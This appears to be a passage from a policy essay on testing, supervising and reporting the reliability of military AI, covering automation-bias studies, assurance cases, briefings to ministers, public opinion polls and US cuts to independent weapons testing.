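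Distrusting the machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one. The manual that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote came three years later, so it is not evidence of what this crew had learned.

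Disuse is the refusal to use a system that would help. After the second Patriot loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did no harm in this case.

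Weak testing can cause disuse as well as accidents. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then bypass it. Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. That requires the test results that supervision is supposed to replace. An analyst who knows that the vehicle finder struggles with white lorries can check snow-covered roads more carefully, instead of having to distrust all of its results or none of them.

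### Experiments with civilians and cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

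People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure willingness to follow advice, not accuracy. The respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little skill with which to judge any advice.

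In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 soon-to-be officers, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These estimates allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

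Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Future officers' attention to testing is encouraging, but it also means that a false claim of thorough testing could mislead them. It did so here, since both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results but acknowledge that their design cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they answered three years after the civilians, when AI chatbots had become common.

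The 8.3% does not mean that officers will catch more than 90% of a machine's errors. The participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas an analyst using the vehicle finder sees the box immediately. Wrong advice was also common in the experiment, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate, as a good military system should be. The experiment could not measure failures to act when a system gives no warning.

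The evidence on refusal is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that refusal is more common than over-reliance. Those figures are probably much too high, because the researchers counted people as rejecting advice whenever they kept their original answer. The number of trials nearly equals the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people whose original answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

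### Testing the team

The practical answer is to test supervisors and software together, as the March 2026 American request for an evaluation system proposed. The test has to measure both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless.

Real errors may be too rare to measure the catch rate quickly. If 1 box in 100 is false, analysts have to check about 3,000 boxes to encounter 30 false ones. The team can save time by seeding known errors, for example by adding recorded clips that contain false boxes to an exercise. The seeded errors should include plausible ones and be rare enough that analysts do not start to expect them. The team also has to make sure nobody acts on them, which rules out seeding errors in live targeting.

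Catch rates measured in a quiet office are a poor guide to those in a headquarters under attack, so the team should measure them at several speeds. Suppose the team seeds 30 errors at each of three speeds, and 1 in 100 of the software's own boxes is false.

| Boxes per analyst per hour | Seeded errors caught | False boxes that get through per 1,000 | False boxes that get through per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
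| 60 | 27 of 30 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 120 | 21 of 30 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 240 | 12 of 30 | 6 | 1.44 |

When analysts work four times as fast, 24 times as many errors get through each hour. The army could therefore count supervision as a control only up to 60 boxes an hour. Above that speed, the assurance case would assume that the analysts catch no errors, and the software would have to meet the army's limit on errors by itself. To stay within 60 boxes an hour, the army can assign more analysts or have the software hold boxes in a queue.

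Even at the slowest speed, if analysts catch 27 of 30 errors, the team can be 95% confident only that they catch at least 76% of errors. The team should spread the errors over many analysts and include the last hours of a night shift, because testing one rested person on all 30 provides little evidence about the others.

In war, an army may not control the tempo. At a thousand targets a day, the rate at the opening of the Iran campaign, a single team working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. A supervisor with ten seconds or less, as the Patriot crew had, can hardly count as a control.

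Training people on failures can raise the catch rate. After the 2003 losses, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended Patriot exercises with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". By 2017, Hawley reports, the Army was training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classifications, but it had not made the training much longer. People's skills also fade when a machine does most of a task for them. This was a concern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft. Analysts who use the vehicle finder should therefore regularly search some raw video without it.

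### Supervision that adds little reliability

Some people would keep a human supervisor for legal and moral reasons, even if tests showed that the supervisor caught almost no mistakes. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. These duties fall on people, and an army cannot hand them to software even if the software makes fewer mistakes. The moral reason is that a decision to kill should belong to someone who can understand what it means and answer for it. The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control" for this reason, and links that control to human responsibility and accountability.

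This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, but it does not justify weaker testing. The argument also assumes that the person has real control. Hawley writes that the American requirement for "positive human control" over such systems has never had a clear definition, and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone sit at the console. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer who had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A supervisor in that position takes the blame for a decision he had little chance of getting right.

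People can have more control if they set limits beforehand, as British policy allows. A commander with hours to think can forbid a weapon's use near a busy road. A supervisor who cannot catch individual errors can still stop the weapon after the first wrong strike. These powers partly meet the legal and moral demand without depending on a judgement made in ten seconds.

An assurance case should therefore list supervision once as a legal duty and again as a control, with its measured catch rate and maximum tempo. If nobody has measured the catch rate, the risk owner should assume it is zero when calculating the residual risk.

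## How should reliability be reported to commanders and ministers?

Few of the people who accept residual risk calculate it themselves. In the UK, the most serious cases go to one of the Ministry of Defence's top civil servants or to a minister, who may have ten minutes and a single page. If that page leaves out the analysts' catch rate, the figure can't affect the decision, however carefully it was measured. The page's contents should depend on the decision its reader has to make.

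| Decision | What the leader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Buy the system | How it compares with the present method on the force's own tasks, and whether the supplier will allow tests of each new version |
| Field it | Whether the evidence meets the limit set before the trials, and what risk remains |
| Restrict it | In which conditions it does worse, and whether a unit can recognise them |
| Withdraw it | How it has performed lately, and what the unit would use instead |
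| Rely on one output | How often such outputs are right in present conditions, and what other evidence supports this one |

Before relying on a single output, a commander has to know that it came from AI. The UK Ministry of Defence requires documents and images made with AI to carry a statement that they were. The ministry's directive recommends that when AI advises an operator, teams also identify other sources of information and where those sources came from.

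### Why "94% accurate" is not enough

Suppose a system detects 94% of targets and wrongly flags 6% of everything else, and 1 object in 100 is a target. Among 10,000 objects, it flags 94 of the 100 targets and 594 of the 9,900 other objects. Only about 14% of its 688 alerts are targets.

The system classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so it is 94% accurate. But a system that never raised an alert would classify 9,900 correctly, making it 99% accurate.

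The share of objects that are targets is called the base rate. If the base rate is b, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are correct is

bd / [bd + (1 − b)f].

| Objects that are targets | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

A supplier can therefore honestly report that 94% of alerts were correct in a test where half the objects were targets. Testers need many targets to measure the detection rate, but that percentage would not hold on a quiet road, where few objects are targets.

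Even if the system found every target, the share of its alerts that were correct would rise only from 13.7% to 14.4%. To make half of them correct, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 6% to below 1%.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the commander does with an alert. It helps an analyst, who has to check about seven alerts to find one target instead of 100 objects, but nobody could justify a strike with a 14% chance of being right. A second source makes alerts more reliable if its errors are unrelated to the first's. If it had the same error rates, it would confirm 88 of the 94 targets and 36 of the 594 false alarms, so 71% of the alerts that passed both would be correct.

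British intelligence analysts describe likelihood with the Probability Yardstick, a scale that matches set phrases to ranges of percentages. An object flagged by this system has a 14% chance of being a target, which is "highly unlikely" on that scale, even though it is about 14 times as likely to be a target as an object picked at random.

### What senior officials asked for

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how such information reaches the top of the British government. Two intelligence bodies commissioned the study, and researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, carried it out. Over seven months they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using invented but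 technically plausible results from a machine-learning classifier.

The officials examined these results much more sceptically than they would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could explain, and they wanted confirmation from other sources. They trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. A minority who asked for technical detail led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant, who knew little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

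Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting in layers, with a main text that anyone can follow and technical detail on request. They also recommend offering leaders basic training and a short expert briefing before a high-stakes meeting, and setting up a formal programme to accredit AI systems. The advice is sensible, but it is based on what a small group said it wanted in an exercise where people knew researchers were watching. The study did not test which reporting formats led to better decisions.

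They also propose that analysts reduce a model's many error measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, and then to one rating of statistical confidence. This needs care, because the target detector above could score well on both measures while 86% of its alerts were wrong. The rating is only one input to the analyst's final wording, so the analyst can still account for the base rate, but must remember to do so.

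They also expect officials to ask for less assurance as they get used to AI, and the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. That would be a mistake if only the officials' familiarity with the tool had changed.

### Words or numbers

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In their written report, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author later said he had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount this episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They also analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to common verbal categories made them less accurate.

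Many intelligence organisations still avoid percentages because they fear that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear in experiments with 407 national security professionals and about 3,000 people recruited online. Those who received numbers were less willing to back a risky action and more willing to gather further information than those who received words, so the fear seems misplaced for leaders.

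The people who had to estimate the probabilities themselves became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially those whose judgement was poor to begin with. This matters less for a number that comes from counting misses on 300 flights than for somebody's estimate of whether the enemy will have netting. A report should identify each number as a measurement or a judgement.

An organisation that prefers to report reliability in words can choose them by studying how readers understand them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that readers understood vocabularies built this way better than those then in use at the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence.

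Presentation can also hide the uncertainty in the numbers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes experts who showed AI forecasts directly to lay audiences. The audiences found the future so certain that they no longer saw a need for expert guidance. Experts who were more selective about what they showed kept some of the uncertainty visible. But an expert who selects what a minister sees can also leave out bad news, which is a reason to give the minister access to the full results.

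Language models add a new kind of number, the confidence level they can give for their own answers. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, consider how tools built on such models should express uncertainty so that analysts have calibrated trust in them. Testers have to check these confidence levels too. If a planning assistant marks 200 answers "90% confident" and staff find that 140 are right, its 90% means about 70%. The army can correct the label as long as the model and the type of question stay the same. It should also check that answers with higher labels are right more often. If answers marked "60% confident" are also right about 70% of the time, the labels can't help an officer choose which answers to check first.

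### Model cards, annual statements and readiness levels

According to Peck, the United States asked in March 2026 for an evaluation system whose results decision-makers could easily understand and act on. Armed forces already have several documents that might serve, though each was designed for a different reader.

A model card is a standard record of what a model is for, what data it was trained on and where it is weak. The UK Ministry of Defence has an internal template for one. The ministry's directive requires every model built for real use to come with information such as its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses a model, the risk owner must be satisfied that this information is available. A card helps an engineer choose between models, but it is less useful to a commander because it describes a model in general. A developer's card may not mention the camera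 a brigade uses or the camouflage netting its enemy uses.

A statement of the operating domain comes closer to what a commander needs. The directive requires teams to tell risk owners and operators which conditions the AI was designed for, which known vulnerabilities remain, and which likely failures they could not design out. This list can run to many pages, so someone has to pick out the few items that could change the decision.

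At a higher level, the executive board of each main defence organisation must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual assurance statement, with evidence that an auditor could check. The senior officers who prepare these statements do not test or certify systems, so a statement can assure a minister that the Army has a process for managing risk, but not that the vehicle finder works in fog. The UK Ministry of Defence summarised the first set in October 2025, describing its progress as at a "formative stage" and stressing that senior leaders need continued training in AI.

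Engineers also rate equipment by technology readiness level, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operations. The level measures how far development has gone, so software that has worked in a realistic trial could get the same level whether it missed 8 lorries in 100 or 14.

### One page for the vehicle finder

None of these documents puts the decision, the evidence and the limits on one page. Such a page for the drone-video software could look like this.

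| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | May all brigades use version 1 on clear days? One brigade uses it now. |
| Tested conditions | Farmland in daylight, visibility of at least three kilometres, present camera and laptop |
| Lorries missed | 25 of 300, or 8 in 100 (95% interval: 6 to 12). The limit is 15. Analysts alone miss 18 to 20. |
| False boxes | 3 of 300, or 1 in 100 (95% interval: 0.3 to 3). Expect about 1 in 11 on roads with a tenth of the traffic. |
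| Known weaknesses | Missed 27 of 30 lorries under netting and 18 of 60 in dense fog |
| Not tested | Night, snow, towns, woodland, other cameras, a jammed video link |
| Residual risk | A column under netting could pass unseen, so no one may report a road as empty because the software marked nothing. Analysts checking up to 60 boxes an hour let through about 1 false box for every 1,000 drawn. |
| Approval ends if | The running score of misses reaches 26; the software, camera or laptop changes; analysts stop checking boxes; or six months pass |
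| Disagreement | The test team wants trials on quiet roads before boxes may redirect a second drone. |
| Risk owner | Name, signature and date |

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each result. They do not allow for an enemy who changes his behaviour, so netting has its own line.

The false-box entry takes account of how common lorries are. In the trials, the software drew 1,000 boxes, about 990 around lorries and 10 around other objects, such as farm trailers. On a road with a tenth as many lorries and just as many trailers, it would draw 99 correct boxes for every 10 false ones, so about 1 in 11 would be false. That would exceed the army's limit of 1 in 20 for letting boxes redirect a second drone, so the test team wants more trials.

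A report should list untested conditions, because if it doesn't mention snow, a reader may assume that the software works in snow. The full assurance case belongs in an annex, where the leader's scientific adviser can check it.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

The page has to survive the journey to the minister's desk, and several things can change it on the way.

Optimism is the best documented of these. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most of the officials were asked to estimate the chance that a statement about world affairs was true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. Forecasts are often scored by squared error, where lower is better. These 90% judgements average about 0.35, while answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

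The officials answered the survey quickly, and careful written judgements can differ. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence office found that its analysts were not confident enough. But a programme manager who tells a general in passing that the software is "90% ready" is making the kind of quick judgement that the survey measured.

In the same study, two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, which is the most encouraging evidence for any safeguard. An army would still have to find out whether the effect lasts and extends to judgements about its own equipment, but the training is so short that there is little reason not to try it. The officials were also especially prone to believe false statements, so a leader who asks how likely a system is to meet its limit should also ask how likely it is to fail, and why.

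A traffic-light summary loses more information. A single amber light for the vehicle finder's whole assurance case would hide that the software passed on clear days and failed in dense fog. Ratings also tend to improve as they move up the chain of command. If an amber rating passes through four levels of management, and each has a one-in-five chance of turning it green and never turns green back to amber, it arrives as amber only 41% of the time. The army can limit both problems by fixing a rule for each colour before the trial, rating each condition separately, and sending the original page up with the summary.

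Security classification can remove facts that a leader needs. A force has good reason to keep its netting results secret, since an opponent could use them. But if a less secret version of the page omits them, its readers will believe that an unmarked road is empty. The author can instead replace the results with a statement that units must not use the software to declare a road clear. The risk owner must see both the results and the restriction, because the directive requires teams to report known vulnerabilities to that person.

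Pressure to report progress is harder to counter. A programme that needs approval to keep its money may play down problems, as happened in the 2006 request to release Patriot software. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence before the Iraq war found, as Hughes and colleagues recount, that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the evidence. He called for clear statements of how reliable sources were and for a culture that welcomes challenge. Test teams could apply this by sending their results directly to the risk owner as well as to the programme, and by writing the line on disagreement themselves. The case for doing so rests on inquiries into past failures, since nobody seems to have tested it in an experiment.

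Leaders can also track how accurate a programme manager's forecasts are. Before each trial, the manager writes down the chance that the system will meet its limit, and someone outside the programme records the result. If a manager gives a 90% chance before each of 20 trials and only 11 succeed, the leader can discount that manager's next 90% forecast.

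## What can the public be told, and does it build trust?

Many test results are secret, so members of the public, unlike a minister, usually can't send for the results behind a one-page summary. They have to decide how far to believe what the armed forces tell them.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. Since 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence has taken advice from an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of outside experts and officials. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record a suggestion that trust results from sufficient reliability, explainability and predictability, as it does with air travel. But people may also trust a system because someone has praised it, as the West Point cadets did when researchers described an adviser as extensively tested.

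The ministry should therefore aim for the level of public confidence that the evidence warrants, which will sometimes be low. Parliament has less reason to question a faulty system that the public trusts, and the armed forces may field it too soon. Ministers may also hold back a sound system because the public distrusts it.

### What people think of different uses

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) compares opinions on six military uses of AI. In early 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries to rate each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

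| What the AI does | UK average | US average | German average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
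| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 |

The last use had the lowest average in all nine countries, but that average was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. British opinion on it was divided, with answers spread almost as widely as if equal numbers of people had chosen each point from 1 to 7. For each use, 21 to 24% of British respondents said they could not judge it.

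None of the six uses is office work. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a literature review, cites a 2024 study in which people accepted AI for logistics but not for lethal decisions. This suggests people would also accept office tools, though a personnel tool that treats officers unfairly might worry them more than one that tracks spare parts.

Survey answers about weapons depend heavily on the wording. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans think a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Yet in the Ipsos survey, conducted at the same time, Americans on average slightly favoured a system that destroys enemy units by itself. Ipsos described a "defense system" on a battlefield, while Morning Consult asked about a general rule. The timing may also have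 mattered. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that Morning Consult surveyed its 1,976 adults during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

The same gap appears within the Ipsos survey. British respondents gave an average of 6.13 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. A campaigner quoting that figure and an official quoting the 3.89 would both be accurate.

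Poll answers also change when the question mentions a rival. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinions shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. Gallup adds that many Americans see promise in AI for detecting threats and analysing intelligence. UK Defence Journal reports broad British support for investment in military AI, but the poll question mentioned competition with China.

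Some poll questions combine two issues. In March 2026, Morning Consult (2026) asked 2,200 American adults whether the military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Two-thirds said yes (43% definitely, 23% probably). Someone who objects only to surveillance would also say yes, so the result can't show how many people object to the weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that commissioned the poll, gives a margin of error of two percentage points, which accounts for sampling error but not for the question's ambiguity.

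In the February survey, 75% of respondents said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Few of them can have seen any test results, so their answers are poor evidence of how reliable any system is, though they are good evidence of what the public will demand.

Public opinion of military AI may have little to do with military systems. Jungherr and colleagues found that the best predictor of support was whether respondents thought AI in general benefits society, followed by their willingness to use military force. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that general views of AI cause support for military AI. But if they do, a ministry could publish excellent evidence about a drone and still lose support because people dislike chatbots. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes American views of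 AI as souring while use of it grows. The level of public support is therefore a poor measure of whether disclosure is working.

### What the armed forces can publish

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires defence to be seen to be ethical as well as behave ethically, and calls for as much transparency as security allows. Where there are good reasons not to give people full visibility, it recommends finding another way to give them sufficient understanding. The directive itself is only partly disclosed. In many places, the public version replaces the name of a rule with the words "extant internal policy", so readers learn that a rule exists but can't look it up.

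Much of what the public needs to know is less sensitive than the vehicle finder's results on netting. A reasonable division might look like this.

| Subject | What to publish | What to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for approval | Who approves each level of risk, and on what evidence | Performance limits that an opponent could exploit |
| Systems in use | The number at each risk rating, by type of task | Names, units and locations |
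| Incidents | The harm, and what the force corrected, after a delay | The weakness, while an opponent could still use it |
| Audits | The main findings, and whether the force acted on them | Technical details of particular systems |
| Classified evidence | The conclusions of reviewers cleared to see it | The evidence itself |

The British ministry could easily publish the number of systems at each of the directive's risk ratings. Officials would only need to count them once a year, and they could combine two categories where a total is so small that it would identify a secret project.

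Silence about an incident doesn't always keep it secret. When Reuters reported the 2025 collision of two American drone boats, the US Navy declined to comment. Opponents could still read about the failure, and the public had no official account of what the Navy had corrected.

Cleared reviewers are outsiders with permission to read classified evidence. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament already oversees the intelligence agencies this way, examining secret material in private and publishing reports with the sensitive passages removed. Reviewers of military AI could do the same with assurance cases.

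Reviewers would not have to read every case. Suppose the ministry has 60 assurance cases for its riskiest systems, and 12 of them contain a serious fault. If reviewers pick 12 cases at random and can recognise such a fault, they have only a 5% chance of missing every faulty case. If they find none, they can tell the public with 95% confidence that fewer than 12 of the 60 are faulty. This works only if the reviewers choose the cases, because the ministry could leave out the faulty ones. The reviewers should also publish how many files they asked for and didn't get.

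### What the Lords asked for

The ministry said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach. The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems wrote in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, that it had "not found this yet to be the case".

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, February 2024), the government accepted that it had more to do but did not agree to everything the committee wanted.

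The committee asked for annual figures on AI spending. The ministry answered that AI is usually one part of a larger programme, so its cost is as hard to separate as the value of the AI in a smartphone. This is a fair objection to a spending figure, but the ministry could still count the uses it has already rated for risk.

The committee also wanted official definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons. The ministry refused because people who want a ban tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for one, and adversaries could exploit the resulting legal pressure while ignoring the rules themselves. This concern is more about legal commitments than military secrets, but the refusal still limits what the public can learn. Without an agreed definition, nobody can say how many such weapons Britain has or whether the number is growing.

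The committee warned the government not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. The ministry replied that it had given the committee closed briefings, and promised to share suitable information about classified programmes with Parliament. Such briefings are useful, but the ministry decides what is suitable to share, whereas reviewers with security clearance would choose which files to read. The ministry said it was examining how far an independent expert group could consider sensitive cases.

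The committee also asked the ministry to engage with the public. The ministry replied that it doesn't usually consult or poll the public at large, and that it relies on events, outside research and its ethics panel.

### The ethics panel's advice

The reply did make the panel more open. The ministry agreed to publish the panel's terms of reference, its membership and the minutes of its first six meetings. By May 2024 the ministry had published the earlier minutes, promised to keep publishing minutes, and planned to disclose members' conflicts of interest. This disclosure matters because the panel includes an engineer from BAE Systems, which sells weapons, and the head of an organisation that campaigns on them.

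The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a discussion on 3 December about updating the ministry's policy on responsible AI. Members thought the proposed case studies lacked a focus on trust. Documents from a few years earlier had tried to convince readers of AI's potential, but members said new ones should help people understand particular products, including their limitations. The case studies could also describe each project's trade-offs and identify the kinds of people who made the decisions.

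A case study of the vehicle finder along these lines would report that the army refused to let analysts use the tool in dense fog, and why. It would also report who weighed the missed lorries against the analysts' time, but it wouldn't need to give the visibility limit.

The panel asked the ministry to define AI clearly enough to prevent "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims that a product uses AI. It also warned that users will tire of systems that do less than promised.

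The ministry deserves credit for publishing these criticisms. But the panel gives advice and does not approve systems, and its infrequent meetings have left it little time to advise. It held its sixth meeting in September 2023 and its eleventh in December 2025, ten months after its tenth. Members asked to meet more often, and the chair promised a schedule.

### Would disclosure help opponents?

Besides obvious secrets such as the netting results, an army has to consider facts that are dangerous only in combination. If an army announces that it has suspended a drone-video tool, and a newspaper reports that one brigade has gone back to watching raw video, an opponent can work out where the army now finds vehicles more slowly.

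Publishing information later and in combined totals reduces this danger. An annual count of suspended systems is much less useful to an opponent than a notice on the day of each suspension, and details of a repaired fault are usually less useful than details of a current one. Opponents also learn from their own experience. If their lorries keep getting through under netting, they will notice whether or not Britain reports the fault. This argument is weaker for a weapon that has never been in combat, because the enemy has had no chance to experiment. The public may then have to rely almost entirely on cleared reviewers.

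### Are published principles just publicity?

A ministry can publish a promise of reliable AI without changing any of its systems. The public may have the same doubts about case studies if the ministry picks successful projects. The panel's advice included a strong communications plan with "senior champions", which could either explain the policy or advertise it.

Principles still have some value, because they give Parliament and journalists a standard to hold the ministry to. The Lords committee did this when it compared the ministry's claims about transparency with its own findings. But outsiders can make such comparisons regularly only if they also have facts that might embarrass the ministry, such as how many systems it has withdrawn or how many audit recommendations are overdue. The ministry could make its case studies more credible by committing beforehand to include a project it stopped.

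### Does admitting failure lower confidence?

Officials may worry that honest reports of failure, which are meant to build confidence, will destroy it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from civilian health. In 2021 the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes that compared vague, reassuring information about a Covid vaccine with open information about its drawbacks. Learning of the drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. The vague information didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered their trust.

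If people respond to military AI as they do to vaccines, admitting a fault would reduce support for the system but increase trust in the armed forces. The comparison is uncertain because disclosing a vaccine's known drawback is different from admitting to an accident that has already killed someone, and because people can refuse a vaccine but can't opt out of their country's weapons.

The ministry could test this. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) used survey experiments to study Americans' trust in military AI and whom they blame when a mistake kills civilians. A similar experiment could give people honest notices about two invented systems, one sound and one faulty. Suppose half the participants would trust each system before reading its notice. If the notices raise trust in the sound system to 60% and lower trust in the faulty one to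 35%, they are helping people judge. If trust in both rises to 65%, the notices are persuading readers without helping them tell which system deserves their trust.

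## What happened when the United States put speed first?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published two reports in 2026 on the checks on American weapons and military AI. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, was then trying to field AI much faster. GAO found in both reports that too few people were doing the checking. Neither report ties a particular failure to fast fielding, and much of the evidence is older than the policy of fielding AI faster.

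### The rules before 2026

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve some weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive is department policy, not law, so the department can change it.

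The rules for AI in general were weaker. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum with six tenets of "Responsible AI". According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, the tenets mainly stress oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of them, told NPR that the document was only a memo, though the department had signalled that people should follow it. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks and presented them as a way to go faster, on the grounds that people adopt a system sooner when they trust it.

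Independent operational testing had the strongest legal basis. In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. The office oversees trials in realistic conditions and reports to the Secretary and to Congress. The law requires major weapons to go through these trials before full production.

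### The cut at the test office

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the test office to reduce its workforce and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. His memorandum left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. *MIT Technology Review* reported that the office previously had 94 people, so it lost about half its staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. In 2025 the office had 173 weapon programmes on its list, nearly four for every member of staff, up from fewer than two. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure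 rooms made classified work harder.

The officers also warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They had reason to object to cuts in their own office, so this forecast deserves some caution. The two months of disrupted data are stronger evidence. GAO reports a higher risk but no known case of a faulty weapon reaching troops undetected, though such a case would also be harder to find with fewer people documenting faults.

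The middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and equipment that can enter service within a few years, raises a further worry for AI. Officers feared that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire testing requirements.

### The strategy of 9 January 2026

Seven months after that cut, Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum ordering an "AI-first" force. In it, the Department of War (2026) asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

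Under the best-known provision, the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, must agree arrangements with suppliers that enable the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and this ability becomes a primary criterion in buying them. A programme could still have a model ready on day 30, find that it invents bridge limits, and refuse it. The wording is therefore looser than commentators often suggest when they describe it as an order to field every new model within a month.

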